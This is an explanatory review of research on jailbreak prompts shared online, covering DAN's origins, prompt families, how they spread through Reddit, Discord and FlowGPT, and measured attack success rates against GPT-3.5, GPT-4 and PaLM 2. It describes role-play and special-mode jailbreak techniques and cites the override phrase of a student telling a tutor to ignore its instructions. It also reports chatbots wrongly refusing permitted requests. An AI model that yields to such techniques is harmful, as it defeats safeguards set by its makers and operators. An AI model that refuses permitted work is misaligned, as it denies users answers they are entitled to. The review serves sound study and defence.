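# Jailbreak prompts shared among ordinary users, and how students try to get past chatbot refusals

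## What jailbreak prompts are and why people share them

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a chatbot give an answer it would otherwise refuse. People began writing them within days of the release of OpenAI's ChatGPT in late November 2022, and soon posted them on Reddit, Discord and dedicated websites. A shared prompt is one that a user copies from such a place instead of writing it. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, reported for Bloomberg that the word "jailbreak" is a nod to the ways iPhone owners got around restrictions to add their own apps.

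Unlike breaking the restrictions on a phone, pasting a jailbreak prompt into a chat window takes no skill. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking chatbots in the winter of ChatGPT's release. They argued that people could now, for the first time, hack computers using everyday language, and that most people who can read could judge the results. Students who try it meet refusals from two kinds of chatbot. General chatbots refuse requests that their makers forbid. Answer-withholding tutors, which are instructed to give hints and explanations but not finished solutions, also refuse to answer homework questions outright.

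### Why a chatbot refuses

A refusal is a reply in which a chatbot declines all or part of a user's request. Refusals come from guardrails, which are any rules or filters, in the model or around it, that limit what a chatbot will say. There are roughly three places to put a guardrail.

The first is the model itself. A language model initially learns to continue text, including harmful text. Its maker then trains it further, typically by having people judge its answers and adjusting the model towards the ones they prefer. Safety training is the part that teaches the model which requests to decline. It makes the model strongly inclined to decline them but doesn't guarantee that it will. Grosse and Ebert (2025) note in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* that users can break safety training by presenting the model with competing objectives.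 The model has also learned to follow instructions, and a request can make that habit conflict with the habit of declining.

The second place is a set of written instructions. A company or school that builds a product on somebody else's model (the operator) puts text before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by their source. Root rules rank highest, and nothing in a conversation can switch them off. System rules, which OpenAI can vary by product or by the user's age, come next, followed by the operator's instructions, the user's requests, and finally defaults that give way to context. A recipe app's chatbot that declines to discuss sports news is following its operator's instructions. The document describes OpenAI's goals, and OpenAI acknowledges in it that its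 released models do not yet fully meet them.

OpenAI kept the ranking when it later rearranged the guidance around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Operators still direct their applications within boundaries that OpenAI sets, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

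Separate filters outside the model may also check the user's message or the chatbot's answer and block whatever falls into a forbidden category. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes these filters as a complement to what the model has learned. A user who gets no answer often cannot tell which of these guardrails was responsible.

For students, the purpose of the refusal matters more. A safety refusal withholds dangerous or sexual content. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a request for help making a bomb, which hits a hard boundary, whereas a user who asks for a humorous roasting overrides only a default. A teaching refusal withholds an answer that is harmless and often easy to find. In an example from the 2025 *Model Spec*, an operator has told the model to tutor a ninth-grade algebra student in maths, offering hints without giving away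 the solution. The student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve a problem about the dimensions of a rectangular garden. OpenAI wants the model to suggest working through the problem together and ask how the student would write it as an equation, rather than start solving it.

The question about the garden doesn't involve anything secret. Under the ranking, a general chatbot without a tutor's instructions should give a full solution, because no higher rule conflicts with the user's request. A root-level safety refusal does not depend on the product in this way.

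Guardrails also cause mistaken refusals, in which a chatbot refuses a request that its own rules permit. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak prompt to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. "It just didn't want to tell me," he said, though a basketball forecast does not seem to break any rule.

Refusals can annoy people even when they are justified. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people a mixture of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers, although they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made it more welcome only when refusals were infrequent. The refusals in this experiment were attributed to a lack of knowledge and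 had nothing to do with safety or homework, so the result applies to those cases by analogy at best. Still, some users may try to get past refusals simply because they are annoyed at not getting an answer.

### "Do Anything Now" and its successors

People were trying to get past chatbot refusals for fun almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. On 4 December 2022, less than a week after the release, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about getting ChatGPT to suggest crimes and called this a game in his post's title (Willison (2022), *A new AI game*). People shared screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit.

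The best-known shared prompt, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, appeared later that month. It casts ChatGPT as an alter ego free of OpenAI's rules. Sources disagree about who posted it first. Getahun's Business Insider article *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023) credits a Reddit user called walkerspider, a college student studying electrical engineering who reported testing the prompt for about an hour and a half before posting it. *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopaedia Know Your Meme, credits a different user and dates the first guide to 15 December 2022. Getahun at least spoke to walkerspider, who had seen others on the forum making deliberately "evil" versions of ChatGPT and wanted a neutral one, partly because the restrictions seemed to be catching content that did not deserve it.

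By February 2023, dozens of Reddit users were building their own versions, and Vice and Business Insider had covered DAN. In April, Bloomberg profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who ran Jailbreak Chat, a website where visitors could add prompts, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged people to push the limits of its models and learned from what they did, but would warn, suspend or ban users who persistently broke its policies.

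OpenAI kept changing its models, so prompts became outdated. This partly explains why people share them. A user who wants a prompt that works this week has to get it from somebody who has tried it this week, and can use votes and version numbers to judge which prompts are current. The person who shares the prompt gets an audience. The maker of one later DAN told Getahun that it was fun to see whether the prompt would get past the filters and how popular the post would get compared with other DAN makers' posts.

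Most shared prompts belong to a few broad types. In a role-play prompt, the user gives the chatbot a character whose rules differ from its own. In a special-mode prompt, the user claims that the chatbot is in a mode where its usual rules are off. In a good-purpose prompt, the user gives a respectable reason for wanting the answer. Many prompts combine several of these types, which makes them long. The 1,405 that Shen and colleagues collected averaged 555 tokens (words or pieces of words), about one and a half times the length of an ordinary prompt.

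### Two ways of counting

A text that long and that peculiar is easy to recognise, and researchers who have access to conversations can search for it. Jailbreaking in the narrow sense therefore means using a recognisable jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues narrow the definition further, to prompts designed to elicit harmful content that the provider's policy forbids. *WildChat* (2024), which collected a million logged conversations with ChatGPT, identified the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in its logs and counted how often they occurred and how many people used them. Many of the jailbreak prompts in the logs were exact copies of texts circulating online. A prompt counted as a success when an automatic classifier flagged the chatbot's reply as toxic or otherwise objectionable, so Riedl's basketball forecast would have counted as a failure.

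Surveys can't rely on the word "jailbreaking", because respondents may not know it or may not apply it to themselves. Inie and colleagues asked 28 people who were deeply involved in the activity what they called it, and only two said jailbreaking. Grosse and Ebert therefore define it broadly as any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limitations. In their 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly, about a quarter had tried to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give.

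The broad definition covers more people than the narrow one, but not all of the same people. It includes a novelist who rewords a request after being refused a gory scene, and a student who asks a tutor for the answer five times in a row. A search for seven known texts would find neither. Someone who pastes in DAN on a first evening with ChatGPT, before meeting any refusal, is in the narrow count but could be missing from the British one, because the survey asked about attempts only if people had reported a refusal. The survey also counts people, separating only those who had tried once (114) from those who had tried several times (117), while a log can also count every use.

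The figure of a quarter of regular users therefore doesn't estimate how many have ever used DAN or anything like it. Grosse and Ebert doubted the label and suggested that "exploring a new technology" might fit most of these cases better. It is clearer to use "jailbreak prompt" only for the text and "attempts to get past a refusal" for anything broader.

### Curiosity or content

Do these attempts show curiosity about the system, or a wish for the content it withholds? At least four motives are in play.

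Curiosity about the system is the motive that enthusiasts describe most vividly. One interviewee of Inie and colleagues would start by asking "would it do this?" and then get trapped in an hour or two of trial and error. Messages that probe what a chatbot will do or how it works are boundary testing, whatever their topic. Entertainment is a related but separate motive, since a person can enjoy an outrageous reply without caring how it came about. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said another interviewee. Content-seeking means trying to get past a refusal because one wants the withheld answer, as a student does who needs the dimensions of the garden by tomorrow morning. Other people also want the content but believe the rules allow it, so they are trying to correct what they see as a mistaken refusal.

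Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed tested models for a living, and many wanted to expose weaknesses before anyone was harmed. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a way to unmask suspected bots on social media. Neither motive is likely to explain much of what students do.

The early testimony is biased because nearly all of it comes from people who made or collected prompts. Inie and colleagues began with the most active participants in online discussions, and the journalists talked mainly to people who wrote prompts. Someone who spends an evening composing a prompt has shown an interest in the puzzle almost by definition, but copying a prompt doesn't show that interest, because the puzzle is already solved and only the answer or the joke remains. We therefore can't assume that the motives of people who make prompts also apply to the far larger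 group who only copy them.

Behaviour offers a way round this. The four motives lead to different expectations about what a person does next.

| Motive | Once the answer arrives | If the same content is freely available elsewhere | After several refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity about the system | Varies the request or the topic and tries again; asks about the rules | Goes on probing | Goes on, since a refusal is informative too |
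| Entertainment | Goes on while the replies amuse; shows them to others | Goes on, since the content hardly matters | Tries something more absurd, or gets bored |
| Content-seeking | Stops, or asks for more on the same subject | Gets it there | Looks for another source |
| Correcting a mistaken refusal | Returns to the interrupted task | May leave, or may clarify the request | Explains what the request was for; complains |

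Whether the information is freely available elsewhere is probably the best test of whether someone using a jailbreak prompt wants the information itself. In April 2023, ChatGPT declined to explain how to pick a lock, a subject hobbyists have written about. Someone who only wants to open a lock will read what they wrote, so a person who keeps working on the chatbot wants something from the chatbot. The topic alone can also show this, when nobody needs the instructions. According to Inie and colleagues, the challenges people set themselves included getting a model to explain how to raise the dead and how to turn the world into paper clips.

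Stopping after a successful reply doesn't reliably show why someone tried a jailbreak. A person who was only curious whether the chatbot would comply has their answer, and may close the window as promptly as someone who wanted the content. Continuing is ambiguous too. A student with ten problems to hand in will come back ten times, and only the topics of the requests, which either follow the worksheet or wander off it, distinguish that student from one who is exploring. With chatbot tutors, the effort of switching also matters. A student may press the tutor for a solution because it is already on the screen, even though a general chatbot that would give it is one tab away, and a log of the tutoring session won't show whether the student opened that tab afterwards.

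A person can also have more than one motive. Albert compared a successful prompt to unlocking the next level of a video game, but he also used jailbreak prompts to get what he considered better imitations of Hemingway, which ChatGPT would write even without a jailbreak. A student may start out wanting the answer to a question and, after the first odd reply, continue for fun.

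## How the prompts spread online

Most of what researchers know about how shared prompts spread comes from a collection that Shen and colleagues assembled between December 2022 and December 2023. They gathered 15,140 prompts of all kinds from 14 sources and identified 1,405 as jailbreak prompts. Their counts cover who posted these prompts, how people changed them and where they appeared next.

### Collecting the prompts

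Shen and colleagues searched Reddit for subreddits (the site's topic forums) with many posts about ChatGPT and kept three: r/ChatGPT, a general forum with 2.3 million accounts; a forum for prompts of all kinds; and r/ChatGPTJailbreak, with 13,500 accounts. Discord is a chat service divided into servers, which people join by invitation. The researchers searched a public directory for servers about ChatGPT, inspected the twenty with the most members and kept six that had channels for collecting prompts. On one of the six, Spreadsheet Warriors, three accounts had posted 61 jailbreak prompts.

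The researchers also took prompts from three websites: AIPRM, a browser extension with a million users that offers ready-made prompts for ChatGPT; FlowGPT, where users post and tag prompts; and Albert's Jailbreak Chat. The remaining prompts came from two existing datasets.

The researchers relied mainly on users' own labels to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. They took Reddit posts tagged "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas", Discord posts with similar tags, FlowGPT prompts tagged "jailbreak", and everything on r/ChatGPTJailbreak and Jailbreak Chat. Where posts followed a standard format, a program extracted the prompts, and the researchers reviewed the results by hand. Three people then sorted a random sample of 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 ordinary ones. Their agreement was 0.925 on Fleiss' kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.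 This figure measures how well the three agreed with one another, not how often they agreed with the users' tags.

| Platform | Sources | Prompts collected | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 | 1,106 | 469 |
| Prompt websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 |

Jailbreak prompts make up 9.3% of the prompts collected, but this doesn't measure how common jailbreaking is. The researchers extracted prompts from r/ChatGPT only if the post had a jailbreak tag, so all 176 prompts from there are jailbreak prompts. They also took 8,754 prompts on any subject from FlowGPT, which lowers the overall percentage.

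The count of 176 is also small compared with the 163,549 posts the researchers gathered from r/ChatGPT. Early in 2023, Garbage Day's *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT* described the same forum as essentially "one big crowdsourced project" for getting ChatGPT to do what it shouldn't, with a particular interest in using it as a replacement for a therapist. The count and the description can both be right, because people can talk about DAN often without posting a new version of it. The newsletter described the forum's mood in the first excited months, whereas the researchers counted only tagged posts that contained a usable prompt, up to November 2023.

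Many of the prompts that users labelled as jailbreaks had only one purpose. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reused the collection to train a program that detects jailbreak prompts, but they wanted only general-purpose prompts, to which a user can attach any question. Of 2,674 distinct texts labelled as jailbreaks, they removed 1,036 single-purpose role-play scenarios, all from FlowGPT. These were often long stories meant to draw sexual content from weakly guarded models. Sorting the rest left 938 general-purpose prompts. Their extract was larger than the 1,405 prompts in the original analysis, so these proportions do not apply exactly to that set.

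The discarded stories still count as jailbreak prompts, but unlike DAN, each is useful only to someone who wants that story.

### Many passers-by and a few regulars

Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreak prompts, 632 (78.7%) did so only once. Shen and colleagues concluded that amateurs did most of the sharing, rather than professional prompt engineers. Posting once is weak evidence of that, because a professional might also post only once. Some support comes from *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), which compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary chatbot conversations on several measures of complexity and found the attempts no more complex, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. An ordinary user could write or edit such prompts, despite their length.

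People who copy a prompt from another amateur may find that it doesn't work, because users don't test prompts systematically before posting them. The comments under the posts were often about whether the prompt worked at all.

A much smaller group of 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, contributing nine each on average. These accounts made up 3.5% of the total but posted roughly 250 prompts, or 18% of the collection. The most prolific, on Discord, posted 36 prompts across three servers in 250 days, discussed strategy with others, and quickly moved from the older GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Users like this helped keep the stock of prompts current. The one-time posters still supplied more of the collection, about 45% if each posted a single prompt.

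These are counts of accounts, and one person may have had accounts on both Reddit and Discord. The 79 prompts from Jailbreak Chat have no recorded authors. The regulars may therefore be somewhat more numerous, or more productive, than these counts show.

### Families of prompts

People who copy a prompt often change it by renaming the character, adding a rule or cutting a paragraph that no longer helps. To trace these variants, Shen and colleagues compared every pair of jailbreak prompts using Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. They converted the distances into similarity scores, linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5, and ran an algorithm that finds clusters with more links between their members than to other prompts. This produced 131 clusters, which the researchers call "communities",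 though "families" is clearer because the members are texts, not people.

About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources, involved two accounts and lasted 42 days, while the larger ones appeared in seven sources, involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days.

DAN and its close variants formed the most widely spread family of jailbreak prompts. The family first appears in the collection on 8 January 2023 and reached other subreddits and Discord servers about a month later. No new versions appeared after October, possibly because OpenAI had blocked them too often. A family of special-mode prompts lasted slightly longer, from February to November. Its prompts averaged 934 tokens, more than twice the DAN family's 426. Jailbreak prompts in general grew longer over the year, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released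 updated models with stronger protections. Users apparently responded to each update by adding text.

Shen and colleagues suggest that a few families lasted much longer than the rest because people pass on prompts that work, which brings in new users who write new variants, while prompts that nobody takes up disappear. This is plausible, but part of the difference comes from measuring a family's lifetime from its first prompt to its last. A family with forty prompts has many more chances of a late one than a family with two. Fame could also keep a family going whether or not its prompts still worked, since people who had read about DAN in the news would have searched for it by name.

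### From forums to websites

Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites last, on average 23 days after their first appearance on one of the other two. The delay makes sense if people mainly used the websites to collect prompts that had already gained a reputation. However, the dates depend on how complete the collection was. DAN had been circulating since December 2022, some weeks before it first appeared in the collection, and the researchers could have missed the beginnings of other prompt families too.

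Some Discord users tried to stop the prompts from spreading. One family of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the comments, Shen and colleagues found users explicitly asking others not to repost the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The maker of a later DAN enjoyed seeing how popular a post would get, but these users gave up an audience to keep a prompt working, which suggests that they wanted to go on using it. Discord remained an important starting point, and *PrompTrend* (2025) traced 42.9% of first-seen jailbreaks to it.

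Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September onwards, websites supplied more than three quarters, and FlowGPT was the main example. Shen and colleagues explain that users had begun to package a jailbreak prompt with a model and release both on a website as a kind of service, while increasingly using the forums for promotion.

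On FlowGPT, a user could open a character and start talking without copying a prompt. The Express Tribune's *FlowGPT creates the GenAI App Store for wild chatbot models* (2024) described the site as an alternative to OpenAI's store of custom chatbots, with minimal restrictions on what people could build. Someone who chats with a character there may never see the jailbreak text behind it, and would have little reason to think they were jailbreaking a chatbot.

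When people began sharing prompts in a different place, what they shared probably changed too. The two newest of the large families appeared only on FlowGPT, and their most distinctive words include "explicit", "char", "player" and "rpg" (role-playing game). That fits with Piet and colleagues' data, from which they excluded a thousand FlowGPT prompts as single-purpose role-play. A good part of the three-quarters figure therefore reflects the growth of erotic and adventure characters, rather than a move of DAN-like prompts to websites on that scale. Users of these characters presumably wanted the story and had little interest in how the chatbot's guardrails worked.

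### Choosing a prompt by vote

Jailbreak Chat helped newcomers who faced dozens of prompts and had no way to judge them. Albert stocked it with his own prompts and ones he had seen on Reddit and other forums, and by April 2023 his newsletter about prompts had several thousand followers, he told Metz. New submissions went through a brief check before they appeared. Only visitors who logged in could vote, and they could change their vote later. The site sorted prompts by upvotes minus downvotes, so the most popular appeared near the top. Most prompts ended in a blank for the visitor's own question, so a person could use one without knowing why it worked.

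Piet and colleagues wanted to estimate which prompts people were using on any given day of 2023. They had 188 archived copies of the site, with vote counts, but no record of which prompts people chose. They assumed that novices pick prompts in proportion to their net votes, and that experienced users pick them in proportion to how fast they are gaining votes. Suppose three prompts have 600, 300 and 100 net votes, and today they gained 5, 5 and 40. A novice would choose the first prompt 60% of the time and the third 10% of the time, while an experienced user would choose the third 80% of the time.

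The researchers did not check this model of how people might choose against real users, but it shows a weakness of voting as a guide for beginners. Votes build up slowly and stay, so a prompt that worked in March keeps its place after OpenAI has blocked it, unless enough people return to vote it down. Newcomers rely on the ranking most, so they are the most likely to get a prompt that no longer works. A vote also records only that a prompt worked for somebody, on a question that the site did not show.

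Shen and colleagues saw no updates to the site after May 2023, and Piet and colleagues describe it as maintained until 2024 and since abandoned. Archived vote counts were still changing in late 2023, so visitors evidently kept using the list for months after it stopped growing.

### The venues in 2025 and 2026

By December 2025, r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 users, about seventeen times as many as in the 2023 collection, and Reddit then banned it. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that the community had no warning and that the notice on its page cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. The notice did not explain how the forum had interfered, and some users guessed that Reddit was protecting its data-sharing deals with AI companies. No news outlet appears to have reported a reversal of the ban.

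Other platforms were tightening their rules at the same time. X announced terms, effective 15 January 2026, that forbid jailbreaking and allow it to close offenders' accounts. PiunikaWeb also reported that GitHub, a site for sharing code, was removing collections of prompts, and that displaced Reddit users were moving to Discord servers or decentralised platforms. It concluded that the "jailbreaking free-for-all" was over.

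In November 2026, Ackles and Whitson (2026), in *Blind Compliance*, described r/ClaudeAIJailbreak, a Reddit forum devoted to Anthropic's chatbot, with 37,000 visitors a week. The maker of one of its most discussed prompts was distributing it through Reddit, GitHub and a personal website, so it would have remained available if any one of them had taken it down. Pixel Envy's *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* describes a group on the messaging service Telegram that worked on jailbreaking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. FlowGPT was still running in February 2026, when the review site PostUnreel reported that it had more than a million characters and bots. That number includes characters of every sort, and most of them may never get past a refusal.

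The ban probably scattered the users more than it stopped them. It also made the activity harder to study, because researchers can search a public subreddit from its first post but must find a Discord server and get an invitation before they can read it.

### TikTok and schools

A fifteen-year-old is perhaps more likely to see a jailbreak prompt in a short video than on a specialist forum, but there is very little evidence on this. In *Seeing ChatGPT Through Students' Eyes*, Haensch, Ball and colleagues (2023) categorised the 100 most-liked English-language TikTok videos with the hashtag #chatgpt on 7 February 2023. Together, the videos had around 250 million views. Forty dealt directly with academic work. Nine promoted tools for disguising ChatGPT's writing from AI detectors, and two complained that ChatGPT's content filters were too strict. Four gave general advice on writing prompts, and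 18 were comedy.

None of their categories was for jailbreak prompts, although Reddit users were building versions of DAN that month. A video about DAN could have been filed under comedy or prompt advice, and a hundred hits may miss what circulates among smaller audiences. Still, the result makes sense for students. ChatGPT would write an essay without a jailbreak, so their obstacle was the teacher's detection software rather than a refusal.

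The University of Bristol's *TikTok has opinions on ChatGPT in education* describes commenters who vouch for or dispute tricks for getting past plagiarism software and suggest their own. Reddit users argued in much the same way over whether the latest jailbreak prompt still worked. Students who wanted such a prompt could have looked in TikTok comments too. Gabb, a company that sells phones for children, says children search TikTok or Reddit for ways around ChatGPT's filters, but it gives no figures and has a product to sell to worried parents.

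Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for YouTube, or for the group chats and shared documents that pupils in one school might use to pass a prompt around. Outsiders cannot see a class group chat, so the lack of a published count does not show that such sharing is rare.

### What public posts leave out

Only a small minority of visitors to jailbreak forums post. r/ClaudeAIJailbreak received 148 contributions a week, or one for every 250 visitors. Some of the other visitors must have copied a prompt, and others only read the arguments or visited once out of curiosity, but the page doesn't show how many did each. Exact copies of well-known prompts in the *WildChat* logs show that people pasted them into ChatGPT, but the number of posts can't be used to calculate how many people did.

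The users' ages are also unknown, because Shen and colleagues deliberately did not try to identify the people behind the accounts. Albert and walkerspider were university students, but we can't infer from this what share of the readers were, let alone how many were schoolchildren.

General-purpose prompts usually don't show why people used them. Of the 938 that Piet and colleagues picked out of the collection, 866 came without a question attached. Someone who copied one of these could have used it to ask for weapon instructions, a love scene, a basketball forecast or a history essay, and the post would look the same. The single-purpose stories on FlowGPT reveal more because the wanted content is written into them. With a general-purpose prompt, what someone wanted is shown by the question they typed at the end, and normally only that person and the chatbot's operator would have a record of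 it.

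## Whether shared prompts work, and whether novices can write their own

People who copy a jailbreak prompt from a forum usually have only votes and comments by which to judge whether it works. Researchers can test it more directly by putting it in front of many questions and counting how many the model answers. The share answered is called the attack success rate.

### Counting the answers

Shen and colleagues ran the largest early test of shared prompts. They chose 13 topics that OpenAI's usage policy restricted in 2023, including plainly harmful ones, such as fraud and hate speech, and some that were not plainly harmful, such as legal opinions, financial advice and political lobbying. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions on each topic, and the researchers checked them by hand. They took five jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 largest families: the earliest, the latest, the one most similar to the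 rest of its family, and two at random. They asked every question five times with every prompt because a chatbot may answer a question once and refuse it the next time.

Each prompt produced 150 replies per topic from each model, or 107,250 replies per model across 55 prompts and 13 topics. A reply counted as a success only if it answered the question. Refusals and general descriptions of the subject counted as failures. If 120 of the 150 replies succeeded, the prompt's success rate on that topic was 80%.

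GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, answered 68.5% of the time on average, and 99.8% of the time with the most effective prompt. Fifteen of the 55 prompts got answers more than 95% of the time. Another 129 less famous prompts, from smaller families, averaged 64.4%. So in the spring of 2023, someone who picked a shared prompt more or less at random had a good chance of getting an answer.

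Much of that chance did not depend on the prompt, because GPT-3.5 answered 41.0% of the same questions without a jailbreak prompt. The questions were "forbidden" because OpenAI's policy ruled out the use, but the model had not learned to refuse all of them. Subtracting this baseline leaves 27.5 percentage points as the prompts' contribution, which varied greatly by topic.

| Topic (GPT-3.5) | No jailbreak prompt | Average prompt | Difference in points | Best prompt |
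|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | +62.5 | 100% |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | +46.4 | 100% |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% | +45.4 | 99.3% |
| Health consultation | 60.0% | 61.6% | +1.6 | 99.3% |
| Legal opinion | 78.0% | 77.9% | −0.1 | 100% |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% | −5.4 | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | −7.1 | 100% |
| All 13 topics | 41.0% | 68.5% | +27.5 | 99.8% |

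The prompts made a large difference on topics where GPT-3.5 otherwise nearly always refused. On health and law, the average prompt barely raised the chance of an answer, and on finance and lobbying it lowered it. Shen and colleagues read the replies and found that the main cause was badly designed prompts. A role-play prompt may assign a character that has nothing to do with the question. In one case, GPT-3.5 readily wrote campaign emails when asked plainly but declined while playing an erotic character, on the grounds that writing such emails was not the character's purpose.

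The subtraction gives only a net figure, because a prompt can win some answers and lose others. On Google's PaLM 2, the average success rate rose only from 52.8% to 55.5%, but it rose from 13% to 49% on illegal activity and fell from 99% to 72% on political lobbying. Users had written most of these prompts for ChatGPT, and the typical one did not transfer well to PaLM 2, although the best still reached 91%.

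A second test from the same period produced much lower figures. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 448 prompts, largely from the same forums and websites, and tried them with 161 questions on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Human annotators scored each reply from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed answer, and anything above 0 counted as a success. Even by this generous standard, the average success rate was only 20% to 29%, depending on the type of prompt. Just four prompts worked consistently on all three models.

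Several differences in method could account for the gap. Yu and colleagues used no questions about lobbying or financial advice, which a chatbot would often have answered anyway. They also tested every prompt they had collected, whereas the 55 came from families that had grown large, perhaps because they worked. GPT-4 resisted much better than GPT-3.5 in their test, while Shen and colleagues measured the same 68.5% on both. Because an attack success rate depends so heavily on the questions, the choice of prompts and the model version, a rate quoted without these details means little.

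Both groups also checked whether longer prompts worked better, since users had been adding text all year. Length correlated weakly with success, at 0.16 among the 55 prompts and 0.21 in the larger collection. Only the second correlation was statistically significant, and it accounts for about 4% of the variation.

### The update of November 2023

Shen and colleagues repeated their test on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The results changed little between the March and June 2023 versions. In the 6 November version, the average success rate of the 55 prompts fell to 10.3%, and 39 of them scored below 10%, including those that had previously worked best. GPT-3.5 still answered the plain questions about as often as before, 41.6% of the time.

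So by the end of 2023, people asking one of these questions did better, on average, without a jailbreak prompt. The most effective of the 55 prompts reached only 47.7%, six percentage points more than asking plainly.

Shen and colleagues then attached harmless questions to the prompts that had stopped working, and GPT-3.5 refused even to add one and one. It had evidently begun to react to the jailbreak prompt itself, whatever the question, and they suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it. If a student had pasted in one of these prompts with an algebra problem at the end, GPT-3.5 would presumably have refused a problem it would otherwise have answered.

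A few prompts still worked after the block, but it most affected the best-known prompts, which a newcomer is likely to find. Prompts from smaller families averaged somewhat higher afterward, at 16.2%.

### Classifiers

The filters around a model are often classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. A company can use them to block known jailbreak prompts without retraining its chatbot. An input classifier checks the user's message and can detect a familiar jailbreak prompt even when the question at the end is new. An output classifier checks only the chatbot's answer, so a new jailbreak prompt does not in itself defeat it, but the classifier still has to detect harm in whatever the model has written.

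The classifiers available to the public in 2023 added little protection. Shen and colleagues tested three on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's moderation tool, which they used to check answers, lowered the average success rate by 9.1 percentage points. A tool from Together, which checked both questions and answers, lowered it by 3.0 points, and one from Nvidia, which checked questions, lowered it by 1.9. Against the most effective prompt, however, OpenAI's tool lowered the success rate by 43 points. The researchers thought the average results were poor because of gaps in the training examples, since an answer could give harmful suggestions without the explicit language a classifier was trained to flag.

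Classifiers also go out of date. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak classifier on the first month of their 2023 data and then left it unchanged. It missed 0.2% of jailbreak prompts at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week, using its own earlier classifications as labels, it missed only 0.3% while wrongly flagging 0.1% of ordinary messages. This worked because shared prompts change gradually, so most new ones resemble earlier ones.

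They also built a slower method for unfamiliar prompts. It separates the suspected jailbreak text from the question, attaches it to known harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. Overall, it missed 4.1% of prompts, more than the classifier did, and raised ten times as many false alarms, but it caught some new kinds that the classifier had missed.

The false alarms matter because a chatbot handles far more ordinary messages than jailbreak attempts. With a million harmless messages a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces a thousand mistaken refusals, and 1% produces ten thousand. A company that wants to catch more jailbreak prompts has to accept more mistaken refusals or build a better classifier.

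Piet and colleagues assumed that users would not know about the classifier or try to get around it. That is quite realistic for someone who pastes in a copied prompt, but not for the regulars on a jailbreak forum.

### Community prompts in 2025

*PrompTrend* tested jailbreak texts that users shared on Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums, which its software collected between January and May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had 198 texts. They reworded each one in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models, four from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Only 2.0% of the attempts produced harmful content. The success rate was 2.8% for texts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit, 1.7% for security forums and 1.3% for GitHub.

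These success rates are for 71 rewordings of each prompt. A user would normally paste the original, and many of the rewordings could have spoiled a prompt that worked in its original form. An average of 2.0% also means that one or two of the 71 versions succeeded on a typical model. The figures therefore aren't directly comparable with the 68.5% of early 2023, although such a large drop fits with the fall that Shen and colleagues had already seen.

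The test counts in *PrompTrend* are also inconsistent. Testing 198 texts in 71 rewordings on nine models would take 126,522 tests, not the 126,414 stated in the paper, which looks like a slip. The researchers actually ran 199,368 tests and attribute the excess to repeated attempts after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, and there were 312 texts before the researchers removed duplicates. They apparently tested all 312, in which case texts that people had posted several times were counted several times.

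The same arithmetic may explain why a separate analysis, of how risky each text was, gives success rates of 11% for low-risk texts and 17% for moderate-risk ones, when the overall rate is 2.0%. This analysis covers 22,152 tests, which is 312 times 71, so the results for the nine models seem to have been merged. If a reworded text counted as successful when it worked on any of the nine models, these rates are about what one would expect. On that reading, a person would succeed about one time in fifty by trying one version on one model, and about one time in seven by trying it on all nine.

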